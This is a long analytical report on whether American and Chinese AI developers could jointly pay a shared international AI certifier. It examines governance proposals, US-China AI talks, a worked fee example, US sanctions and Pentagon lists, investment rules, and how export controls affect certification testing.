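# Whether US and Chinese AI firms could jointly pay a shared international certifier

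## What a shared AI certifier would be and where US-Chinese talks stand

An AI certifier is a body that tests an AI model or its developer against a written standard and then issues or refuses a certificate. An international certifier would do this for developers in several countries, so that one certificate could satisfy customers and regulators in all of them. No such body exists as of December 2026, although researchers and companies have proposed similar ones. Most of the developers it would test are American or Chinese, and Washington and Beijing each restrict the technology that may reach the other. A certifier funded by fees from both groups of companies would therefore need two rival governments to tolerate it. The best-known proposals contain little about how this funding would work, and the official US-Chinese talks on AI have not covered it.

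### What a certifier does and who could pay it

Engineers call this kind of work conformity assessment, which means testing or inspecting something to establish whether it meets a standard. In rough outline, a committee would first write a standard for AI models, which might require that a model refuse to help build a biological weapon even when a user tries hard to get around its safeguards. A developer would then apply and give the certifier access to its model, preferably before release, along with documents on the model's training and safeguards. The certifier's staff would attack and question the model, which takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. They would then write up their findings and issue or refuse the certificate.

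Unlike a licence, a certificate has legal force only where a government gives it some, for example by banning the sale of uncertified models. Elsewhere, a company's willingness to pay for a certificate will depend on how much customers, insurers and regulators value it.

AI models fit this procedure less well than lifts or electrical plugs do, because developers keep changing them. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a certificate based on a single point in time won't work for AI. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead. Continuous monitoring requires permanent staff, and therefore an income every year, even when no one has a new model to test.

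The certifier's income could come from companies, states or donors. Companies would pay fees for certification or membership. States could pay assessed contributions, which each member state owes under an agreed formula, or make voluntary contributions, often for a stated purpose. Foundations and other donors can only give voluntarily and can stop giving.

Fees put the cost on the industry that creates the need for testing, and the larger AI developers could easily afford them. The usual objection is that companies would be paying the body that tests them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it, a model that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose splitting the money by function. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for writing the standards, while company money would go into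 shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. They would also tie each company's multiyear funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. Their proposal concerns an American body. If a certifier had clients in two rival countries, a further worry is that a company's payments might also give its home government (the government of the country where it has its headquarters) influence over the certifier.

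The clients would come from so few countries because the certifier would focus on the most capable models, and few companies can afford the chips, data centres and staff needed to train one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and their closest rivals are mostly Chinese. In July 2026, for example, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive OpenAI and Anthropic systems, according to a Bloomberg report in the insurance trade publication Claims Journal. Developers elsewhere, of which France's Mistral is the best known, would not pay enough in fees to sustain the certifier. It would need Chinese clients to be more than a Western body, and American clients to cover the strongest models.

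### What the proposals leave open about money

The most detailed academic design, proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), is an International AI Organization that would certify state jurisdictions, "not firms or AI projects". It would check whether a country's AI regulation meets agreed minimum standards, and the country's own regulator would deal with the laboratories. To enforce the standards, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. The design borrows from existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for air travel.

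Trager and colleagues keep the organisation out of the laboratories partly to protect secrets. They expect states with leading developers to worry less about the spread of their technology if a domestic regulator does the inspecting, and they warn that some states might try to use an international monitor to obtain it. If the organisation's clients are states, the obvious payers are states too, and joint payment by US and Chinese firms hardly comes up. The question does arise if the organisation also monitors firms directly, as an optional service to states that want it, because somebody would have to pay for those tests. According to the executive summary, developing states would be able to participate at low cost, but it gives no budget, formula or fee.

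OpenAI's position of May 2026 is closer to a shared body, at least in its membership. The company supported a global AI governance body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. Certification standards are built from benchmarks, so it would be a short step to issuing certificates. The reported outline doesn't cover who would pay. American leadership would make funding harder to arrange, because Chinese companies would be sending money to an institution steered by a rival government, and Beijing would have to accept that.

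On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published a plan for a US-led standards body. Claims Journal reported that he wants industry to fund the body so that it can afford talent and computing power, and wants a board of independent technical experts to review the models. The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States.

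Saying that industry will pay leaves most of the financial design unsettled, including how the companies would divide the bill and what would happen if one of them stopped paying after a bad result. Nguyen and colleagues list financing among the matters that remain undefined. The same was true of a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and that the White House was reviewing in July.

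Hassabis's plan would create a national body under US federal oversight, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to pay unless it wanted to sell in the American market. Nguyen and colleagues expect even Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to let an American industry-funded body decide international standards, and Beijing would presumably be more reluctant still. The plan is evidence that a leading American developer wants the industry to pay for testing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has praised it, but neither fact is evidence that either company would pay into a fund alongside DeepSeek.

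### Where the two governments stand

The US and China are holding official talks on AI, but the talks have little substance so far. The two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they named the talks the AI Dialogue and added a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists both, and describes the Dialogue as a way "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. The White House also announced both, using the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,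 2026) notes that the White House did not make clear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The US immediately set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any globalist scheme to control the technology (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

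Within that limit, one item is close to a certifier's work. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods is much less than accepting a common test, and less still than paying a common tester. But a shared standard would have to start from some agreement about what a good test is, and this is the first official agenda to mention the subject explicitly.

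Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump told APEC leaders the same day that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle AI, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

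The day after the meeting, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

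A treaty body with authority over American developers looks out of reach under the present administration. A private body that companies choose to join and pay is not obviously "globalist regulation", although an official could read Trump's wording broadly enough to cover it. A certifier would also need to count on its income for years. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders' trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027 and that they expect to meet again in Miami in December.

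Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November twelve authors from the United States, China and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how each country could check that the other keeps its AI safety commitments. Two of the twelve, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Jaime Villalobos, had also worked on the 2023 proposal for certifying jurisdictions. The paper discusses how to turn broad governance goals into claims that can be checked, and it sorts the methods of checking into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. A certifier that examines models at a developer's invitation would presumably be oversight-based. The paper describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing. Its abstract does not discuss the cost of verification.

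### A worked example

Suppose a certifier based in Geneva has a budget of $100 million a year and eight clients. Four are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and four are Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models). The certifier is fictional, and none of these companies has agreed to such an arrangement. The example assumes that all eight want the certificate, to isolate the question of whether they can pay for it together.

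With equal fees, each developer pays $12.5 million a year and each country's companies supply $50 million. Equal fees are only the simplest starting point, since the sum would be a heavier burden for Moonshot than for Google. If one company leaves, the other seven can make up the loss by paying about $14.3 million each. If all four Chinese companies leave, because Beijing forbids the payments or an American bank refuses to handle them, the four American companies must pay $25 million each or the certifier must halve its work. Even if they paid, only American companies would then fund the certifier, which would defeat the purpose of sharing it.

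Money is also only part of what would cross borders. Each developer sends a fee, but it also sends documents and gives access to a model, and the certifier sends findings back. A rule may permit the payment and forbid the findings, in which case the developer has paid for a test that the certifier cannot finish. Joint payment can work only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Do US sanctions and company lists leave all eight developers free to pay the same certifier?
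- Do US export controls let the certifier receive what it needs for its tests and send its findings back?
- Does Chinese law let the four Chinese developers send the money abroad, along with the data and the model access?
- Could the certifier keep working if either government tried to block the payments, order them or exploit them?
- Can a company pay its fee without buying influence for its home government?
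- Would states accept company fees as the main income, and not insist on assessed contributions?
- Is there a legal form for the certifier, and a route for the money, that both sides can use?

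## Checking whether US sanctions and company lists forbid the payment

As of early December 2026, no US sanctions list bars any of the eight developers in the worked example from paying the certifier. Two of the four Chinese clients, Alibaba and Zhipu, are on US government lists, but those lists restrict Pentagon contracts and exports, not payments. That could change quickly, because the Treasury can add a company to its main sanctions list without warning.

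A lawyer would check the American and Chinese payments separately. US sanctions depend on who receives the money and who else has an interest in it. The certifier is a Swiss body that is not on any list, so Google, an American company, may pay it. Alibaba's payments to the certifier don't change this as long as Alibaba is not under sanctions that freeze its assets.

When Alibaba pays the certifier, neither party is American, so US law applies to the payment only through the people and banks that handle it. Sanctions bind every "US person", which means US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The certifier would probably employ some US persons, since many experienced model testers are American, and a dollar payment normally passes through an American bank. Whether these people and banks may handle Alibaba's money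 depends on which list Alibaba is on.

### What each list forbids

The SDN List is the most severe of these lists. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs financial sanctions, decides who goes on it. US persons must freeze any assets they hold that belong to a listed company, and may not deal with the company without a licence. The ban covers services as well as payments, so an American tester could not invoice a listed developer or examine its model.

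A company can face nearly the same restrictions without being on the SDN List. On 19 October 2026 OFAC sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act and put them on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, which is for companies whose penalties the government chooses from a menu in the law. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the penalties, which freeze all the entities' property, prohibit every transaction with them except the import of goods, and ban bank transfers and currency dealings within US jurisdiction. The import exception wouldn't cover a certificate, because a certificate is not an imported good. A certifier that searched only the SDN List for its clients' names would miss companies like these.

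Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, the NS-CMIC List, is much narrower. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026) explain in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* that it forbids US persons to buy or sell a listed company's publicly traded securities. A certification fee is not a security, so a listing would not affect the payment, but it would hurt clients with traded shares, such as Alibaba in New York and Zhipu in Hong Kong.

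The 1260H List names companies that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026), a listing does not by itself impose sanctions or prohibit commercial transactions with the company. It directly affects Pentagon contracting, which matters more to the certifier's American clients than to the certifier.

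The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, maintains the Entity List. Sending a listed organisation items covered by those controls requires a licence. Taking a fee from a listed organisation is not an export, but the list does limit the technology that the certifier could send back with its findings.

### Where the four Chinese clients stand

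The table gives each client's status in early December 2026, according to public reports. The certifier would have to search the official lists again before each payment.

| Client | SDN List or equivalent freeze | Military-industrial list (NS-CMIC) | 1260H List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No, but an official panel has approved a listing |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No |
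| Zhipu | No | No | No | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes, since 8 June 2026 | No |

DeepSeek's row is clean partly for diplomatic reasons. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would not stop DeepSeek from paying the fee, but it would make DeepSeek harder to test.

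The Pentagon listed Alibaba, citing its projects with the industry ministry and its indirect affiliation with the body that supervises China's state-owned companies. Alibaba denies being a military company and has sued. The criteria are broad, and Cleary Gottlieb (2026) notes that state help through programmes for promising smaller companies can count. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* reports that the Pentagon used that ground against the robot maker Unitree. The other three clients could meet similar criteria if the Pentagon found that they operate in the United States, even indirectly.

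A 1260H listing can also lead to a stricter one. The COINS Act, which Congress passed as part of the 2026 defence authorisation law, requires the President to report on whether companies on the 1260H List qualify for the military-industrial list. Alibaba could therefore end up on both lists, but its fee would still be lawful.

Moonshot is on none of the lists but may face the greatest danger of a full freeze. In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The same week Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*,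 2026). No public report shows that the Treasury had carried out the threat by early December.

The administration could use at least two legal tools for this. One is a 2015 executive order on malicious cyber activity, which allows sanctions for stealing trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. OFAC (2022) set out the regulations under that order, and a company sanctioned under it would go on the SDN List. The other is the act used in October, which requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The October case concerned Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing the company's AI secrets. The five sanctioned entities were Ding's start-up, the venture firm MiraclePlus and three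 of MiraclePlus's funds and affiliates.

Distillation may not be theft of this kind. Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files, while a distiller collects answers that the developer sells to any customer. Moonshot could argue that outputs sold to the public aren't secret and that Moonshot at most broke the terms of service. The government could answer that collecting outputs in bulk, through accounts opened under false pretences, is an improper way to extract what the developer keeps secret. A court might take years to decide, and the freeze would apply in the meantime.

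### How the Pentagon's list could affect the American clients

Google and OpenAI sell to the Pentagon, so their lawyers would want to know whether sharing a certifier with Alibaba puts those contracts at risk. The basic ban, in force since 30 June 2026, doesn't put them at risk. It stops the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with a listed company or a body that such a company controls. Cleary Gottlieb points out that the ban doesn't cover other federal agencies.

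The certifier would have to consider control only if it wanted to sell tests to the Pentagon itself. The ban uses the definition of control in US foreign investment rules, under which a minority owner can have control if it can decide important matters. Alibaba would supply one-eighth of the certifier's income. With an ordinary vote, it would be unlikely to control the certifier, but a veto over the budget or the choice of director would make this less clear.

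On 30 June 2027 the ban will widen to cover goods and services that include those of a listed company. Lawyers disagree about how far down the supply chain it will reach. In *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), WilmerHale interprets the law as exempting end products and components that merely contain a listed company's components. Kobes and colleagues think it is still unclear whether the regulations will extend to subcomponents. On either reading, having one body test both companies' models would not make Google's model partly an Alibaba product. But if Alibaba wrote some of the certifier's testing tools and Google built them into a product for the Pentagon, the wider ban might apply.

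Under a separate rule that has applied since 17 January 2026, Pentagon contractors need a waiver to use AI products from listed companies in performing their contracts. This could unintentionally affect a certifier, because testers often use one AI model to attack another or to grade its answers, and Alibaba's Qwen models are freely available for such work. If a Pentagon contract required Google to have its model certified, a test that relied on Qwen could count as prohibited use. The certifier could avoid this by not using Qwen in its tests of American models.

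The rule on shared lobbyists is the most awkward for a shared institution. It bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company if that company, its parent or a subsidiary has a contract with someone who lobbies for a 1260H company. The rule led all of Alibaba's lobbyists to drop the company when it took effect at the end of June, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). On 26 October a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government to stop enforcing the ban on companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The order would not necessarily protect the certifier if another client joined the list, and a higher court could reverse it.

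The certifier would have contracts with both Google and Alibaba. If its staff pressed US officials to recognise its certificates, a critic could say that they were lobbying for every client, including Alibaba, and that Google should lose its Pentagon work. The stronger argument is that they would be lobbying for the certifier, since US lobbying law treats an association, and not its individual members, as the client. But contractors must now make a formal statement to the Pentagon about their lobbyists, and Google's lawyers would want more assurance than this argument gives. The simplest solution is for the certifier not to lobby in Washington and to promise this in its contracts.

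The reaction to Alibaba's listing suggests that American companies might avoid listed Chinese firms even when the law allows them to do business together. The lobbying firms had a concrete reason to drop Alibaba, since their other clients would have lost Pentagon contracts if they had kept it. Google would face no such penalty for sharing a certifier, but it would face political pressure. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party responded to the June list by declaring that no American company should do business with anyone on it. The declaration has no legal force, but some companies might follow it anyway.

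### If one Chinese client went on the SDN List

Suppose Moonshot has paid half of its $12.5 million fee when OFAC puts it on the SDN List. Moonshot then sends the remaining $6.25 million in dollars. The transfer passes through a correspondent bank in New York, an American bank that handles dollars for foreign banks. That bank must freeze the money and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The certifier doesn't receive this second payment, and Moonshot doesn't get it back.

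The certifier's American employees must stop work on Moonshot's model immediately, even if they live in Geneva. They can't write up a nearly finished test or return the unused part of the first payment. An American director who approved such work by Swiss colleagues would also be taking a serious risk.

In principle, the Swiss staff could keep working for Moonshot, which would pay in francs through banks with no American involvement. US law doesn't directly forbid that, but it punishes foreigners who cause Americans to break sanctions. OFAC can also sanction those who supply services to a company on the SDN List. If it sanctioned the certifier, none of the four American clients could pay their fees. The certifier would be risking $50 million from its American clients to keep $12.5 million from Moonshot.

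The shared budget creates a further problem, because US persons may not provide funds for the benefit of a company on the SDN List. If all fees go into one account, Google and OpenAI pay for part of the testing of Moonshot's model. Separate accounts for each client would help, but some costs, such as rent and computing power, are hard to separate. In practice the certifier would have to suspend Moonshot and either do less work or divide the lost fee among the other seven clients.

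It might get some time to do this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that after October's sanctions, OFAC allowed certain transactions needed to wind down existing business until 19 January 2027. Three months is enough to close a contract properly, but a client could not count on finishing its certification in that time. OFAC also doesn't have to grant a wind-down period.

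OFAC's 50 percent rule extends a freeze to companies that are not on any list. If sanctioned persons together own half or more of a company, directly or indirectly, US persons must treat that company as sanctioned. A sanctioned client therefore couldn't pay through a wholly owned subsidiary. Smaller holdings don't trigger the rule. For example, Alibaba had bought about 36 percent of Moonshot by early 2024. If Alibaba were sanctioned, a stake of that size alone would not extend the sanctions to Moonshot.

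The rule could also apply to the certifier, depending on who owns it. If the eight clients were equal shareholders, each would own 12.5 percent. Sanctions on up to three of the four Chinese clients would not extend to the certifier. If all four were sanctioned, their combined share would be exactly 50 percent, and Americans would have to treat the certifier itself as sanctioned. An association or foundation with no owners avoids this problem, because paying a fee doesn't make a client an owner.

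Banks may refuse a payment even when nobody is on the SDN List. A bank earns very little from one transfer, while the maximum civil fine for an unlawful one can be twice its value, or $25 million on a fee of $12.5 million. OFAC can impose a fine even if the bank didn't know it was breaking the rules. A compliance officer might well refuse a payment for AI testing from a company on the 1260H List to an unfamiliar body in Geneva. The certifier would need to talk to its banks before it signed up clients, and to have a second bank ready.

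### Whether an OFAC licence would cover the certifier

OFAC can license activity that its sanctions would otherwise forbid. OFAC's *Sanctions Related to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* explains that a general licence allows all US persons to carry out the activity it describes without applying. A specific licence goes to a named applicant. Many sanctions programmes have a general licence or exemption for international organisations, but it would not automatically cover a new certifier.

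The usual wording covers the official business of the United Nations and its specialised agencies, programmes, funds and related organisations, according to *OFAC general note official business provisions*, a note for sanctions lawyers. OFAC's standard licence also names some bodies outside the UN, including development banks, the Red Cross, and the health funds Gavi and the Global Fund. A certifier with dozens of member states could still fall outside these categories.

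Gavi and the Global Fund show that a body doesn't have to belong to the UN to be included. But many governments back both, and both supply vaccines or medicines to poor countries. Washington would have less reason to include a body that tests Chinese AI models.

The certifier could instead work for a UN agency, since the licences usually cover an agency's contractors and grantees. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets telecommunications standards, is an obvious candidate. But the licence would cover only the agency's official business, so the ITU would first have to make AI certification part of its own work. Even then, the licence might not cover the certifier's private contracts with developers.

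OFAC also writes separate licences for each sanctions programme, and permission under one doesn't carry over to another. The certifier would therefore need to check which programmes its client was sanctioned under. For October's sanctions, OFAC linked two programmes by issuing a general licence that allows what its cyber-related regulations already authorise.

Without a general licence, the certifier or its American staff would have to apply for a specific one. OFAC prioritises applications for humanitarian aid and has a favourable policy towards them, but AI testing would not normally qualify. The agency can also write tailored permissions. On 9 October 2026, *Latest Research System Updates*, a log of OFAC documents, recorded four new general licences connected with sanctions related to the International Criminal Court. The administration of the day decides whether to grant such permissions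 and could also withdraw them. A certifier with a yearly budget to meet should rely on a licence only to wind down or finish urgent work, not to keep a sanctioned client.

### If the certifier were a joint venture

Since January 2025 the Treasury has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The rules cover buying shares, some lending and forming joint ventures. An annual certification fee falls outside them because it pays for a service and gives the payer no stake.

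The analysis would change if the AI firms owned the certifier. The rules apply to a joint venture anywhere in the world if an American company forms it with a Chinese one and knows, or should know, that it will do the kinds of work the rules cover. If Google and Alibaba set up a certifier together in Geneva, the rules would apply only if testing AI models counts as developing them.

The Treasury's definition of development includes testing prototypes, and an unreleased model looks a lot like a prototype. The certifier might therefore count as developing the models it tests, even though it wouldn't train them. In the certifier's favour, the rules are meant to stop American money and expertise from helping China build sensitive technology, and a test that produces only a certificate adds little to a model's capabilities. A detailed report on the model's weaknesses might add more, because the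 developer could use it to improve the model.

If testing did count, the venture would probably be unlawful, not just reportable. The rules prohibit covered investments involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the strongest American models exceed that. The threshold for notifying the Treasury is 10^23 operations, or lower for some uses. One such use is penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. A certifier that built its own AI tools for penetration testing could therefore fall under the rules even if testing alone did not count.

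The definitions may soon change, because the COINS Act put the investment restrictions into statute and gave the Treasury until early 2027 to write new regulations. Founders would need the Treasury's written view before forming a joint venture. An association that issues no shares and pays out no profits would be much safer, because its members would be paying for a service, not investing in a company.

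## Checking what US export controls let the certifier receive and give back

Even if no sanctions list forbids the fee, the certifier must still be able to do the testing that the fee covers. That testing sends models, test software and findings across borders, and some of this material passes between people of different nationalities in the same office. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, cover many of these transfers.

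US export controls allow the certifier to do ordinary testing for seven of the eight clients in the worked example. The exception is Zhipu, which is on the Entity List. Secret tests of dangerous capabilities can raise export-control problems with all four Chinese clients. Since November 2026, the rules may also limit how many advanced chips the certifier can use to test Chinese models.

### What counts as an export

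The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and "technology", meaning the technical information needed to develop, make or use something. They cover anything located in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives sensitive items a number on its Commerce Control List that determines which destinations require a licence. Everything else under the EAR falls into a catch-all class called EAR99, which exporters can send to most of the world, including China, without a licence. Information that anyone can obtain, such as a paper on a public website, is outside the EAR.

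The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover anything located in the United States, so a certifier could violate them by returning a client's own property. Suppose Zhipu sends a tester in California its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how the model behaves. The weights become subject to the EAR when they arrive, and sending them back to Beijing is an export to a company on the US Entity List. The tester should delete its copy instead.

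If a tester in San Francisco shows technology or source code to a Chinese colleague there, BIS also treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident. A similar rule applies abroad, so showing American technology to a Chinese colleague in Geneva can count as sending it on from Switzerland to China. These rules matter only when the material would need a licence for China. EAR99 documents don't need one, so the certifier's Chinese staff could read most of what Google or OpenAI sent.

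Companies on the Entity List lose this freedom. Ward, Townsend and colleagues (2025), in *Commerce Extends U.S. Export Control Restrictions to Affiliates*, explain that most listed organisations need a licence to receive any item covered by the EAR, although some entries are narrower. Zhipu's entry covers all such items. An American test manual that could go to DeepSeek without a licence would therefore need one to go to Zhipu, unless an exception applied. The same would apply if an American colleague showed the manual to an engineer Zhipu had lent to the certifier.

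### How the listing of Huawei disrupted standards work

The exception most useful to a certifier arose from a dispute over telecommunications. On 16 May 2019 BIS put the Chinese equipment maker Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei was one of the main contributors to the technical standards for 5G mobile networks, which engineers from rival companies write together by exchanging proposals. After the listing, an American engineer who shared unpublished technology in a meeting that Huawei attended might be exporting to a listed company.

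Six days later, BIS issued a temporary licence that let US companies keep working on 5G standards alongside Huawei, and it extended the licence until August 2020. In June 2020 it published a more lasting rule, which allowed limited releases of low-level technology and software to Huawei within standards organisations.

The June rule helped only with Huawei, but other listed companies attended the same meetings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) later reported that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, partly because they were unsure what the rules allowed. It also reported that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. BIS concluded that the controls were damaging national security, because other countries would write the standards without American companies.

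In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to every company listed under the Entity List's main provision. The permission still excluded companies restricted under other provisions, and BIS had added more than 400 of those since June 2020. Members of a standards body therefore had to keep checking who was taking part and which rule applied to them. One organisation told BIS it expected its lawyers to keep it away from any meeting that listed companies might attend.

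In July 2024 BIS stopped granting permission for particular recipients and instead declared that certain technology and software are not subject to the EAR when released for standards work. The Entity List then no longer restricts who can receive them, so the rule can cover Zhipu.

BIS took five years to get this far, and it acted because American companies with a large commercial interest in telecommunications standards were losing influence. An AI certifier could similarly argue that if it had no American members, others would set the tests for advanced models. But an administration that rejects global AI governance might not be as sympathetic. The certifier's American clients might also withdraw, as those companies did, long before a court decided what the law required.

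### What the 2024 rule covers

The rule, 15 CFR 734.10(b), defines a standard as a document that sets out, for common and repeated use, rules or characteristics "for products or related processes and production methods". A written standard for AI models fits this definition. So does a standard for how a developer monitors its models, which is what Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying.

A "standards-related activity" includes developing, adopting or applying a standard, and the rule's text explicitly mentions conformity assessment procedures. In its published replies to comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the rule also covers a certification authority that does not belong to the organisation that published the standard, provided the other conditions are met. The certifier could therefore test against a standard that another body wrote.

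The released material must then meet one of three technical conditions: it is EAR99, it is on the control list for anti-terrorism reasons only (the mildest kind of control), or, when the release concerns cryptographic functions, it belongs to specified categories of encryption software and technology. The last condition might cover an AI standard's methods for proving that a model's weights haven't changed since the test.

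The rule covers only technology and software, so the certifier would need a licence for any sealed American server it installed at Zhipu's offices to run its tests, even if all the software on the server qualified.

The other requirement is that the activity be for a published standard, or that the people doing it intend to publish the standard that results. Bureau of Industry and Security officials explained that a standard can count as published even if access requires a fee or membership, as long as any interested member of the public could pay the dues and join. A standard open only to the eight developers would fail this requirement. The simplest way to meet it is to put the standard on a public website.

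BIS made two further changes that suit a certifier. It deleted the phrase limiting the 2022 definition to standards "with which compliance is not mandatory", so the exception would still apply if a government later required AI companies to hold the certificate. BIS also made clear that the rule covers work done after a standard is published, which is when nearly all certification takes place.

The replies still leave some doubt about whether the exception covers the certifier's testing. According to one of them, exchanges of technical data during conformity assessment are covered if they serve "standards-development activities", but testing a finished model doesn't develop a standard. The regulation is broader, because it includes "applying such a standard", and a court would normally give it more weight than the reply. Even so, the certifier would do well to get BIS's written opinion before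 relying on the exception to work with a listed company.

### Three things the certifier might send to Zhipu

If the certifier puts its test questions and grading software online for anyone to download, they count as published and normally fall outside the EAR, whether or not the standards rule applies. Zhipu could then download them too. But a developer can train its model on public questions, so the certifier could not rely on them to measure a dangerous ability.

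A secret test avoids this weakness. Suppose the published standard requires that a model give no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, and the certifier checks this with 500 unpublished questions and a set of reference answers. The rule requires only that the standard be published, so the certifier can argue that the questions merely apply a requirement everyone can read. BIS could answer that developers can't tell what the standard demands without seeing the questions, so the important part of the standard is unpublished.

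BIS's replies to comments don't settle this. One commenter asked BIS to cover confidential sessions at which competing companies test unreleased products against each other. BIS said it agreed with most comments in that group, but it did not specifically address confidential testing.

The contents of the secret test are a bigger problem. A good answer key to a biological test may explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen, and a cyber test may include working tools for breaking into computers. The control list restricts some of this technology and software for reasons other than terrorism, so that material fails the technical conditions even if the standard is public. It would need a licence for any recipient in China, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba couldn't freely receive it either, and the certifier's Chinese staff couldn't freely read it. Some weapons information falls under separate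 State Department rules, which the 2024 exception doesn't change.

The certifier can reduce the problem by keeping the answer key on its own computers and giving the developer only the result. But if it tests Zhipu's model through Zhipu's servers, Zhipu receives every question. To prevent this, the certifier would have to run the model on computers that Zhipu cannot monitor, and it would need advanced chips to do so.

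A report on the model's weaknesses lies between these cases. If Swiss staff in Geneva write it from their own tests of a Chinese model, it may contain no American technology and fall outside the EAR. If the certifier's San Francisco office writes it, the EAR cover it. That report would probably be classified as EAR99, so DeepSeek could receive it without a licence, but Zhipu could receive it only under the standards exception.

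A report that lists the requirements the model failed, with the evidence for each, looks like an ordinary part of conformity assessment. Whether the exception applies becomes less certain as the report moves from findings to advice. "The model reveals this procedure when a user writes in code" is a finding. A recommendation to change Zhipu's training method is closer to technical help, and it would be hard to describe as applying a safety standard if the change made the model more capable in general. The certifier could keep advice out of its reports and leave each developer to work out its own fixes.

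The certifier would also need to check what its American staff could work on, because separate provisions of the EAR restrict what US persons may do to support military-intelligence users in China, even when they send nothing covered by the EAR. BIS listed Zhipu because it believed the company's AI research helped modernise China's military. That alone doesn't make Zhipu a military-intelligence user, but a careful certifier would ask what the tested model was for.

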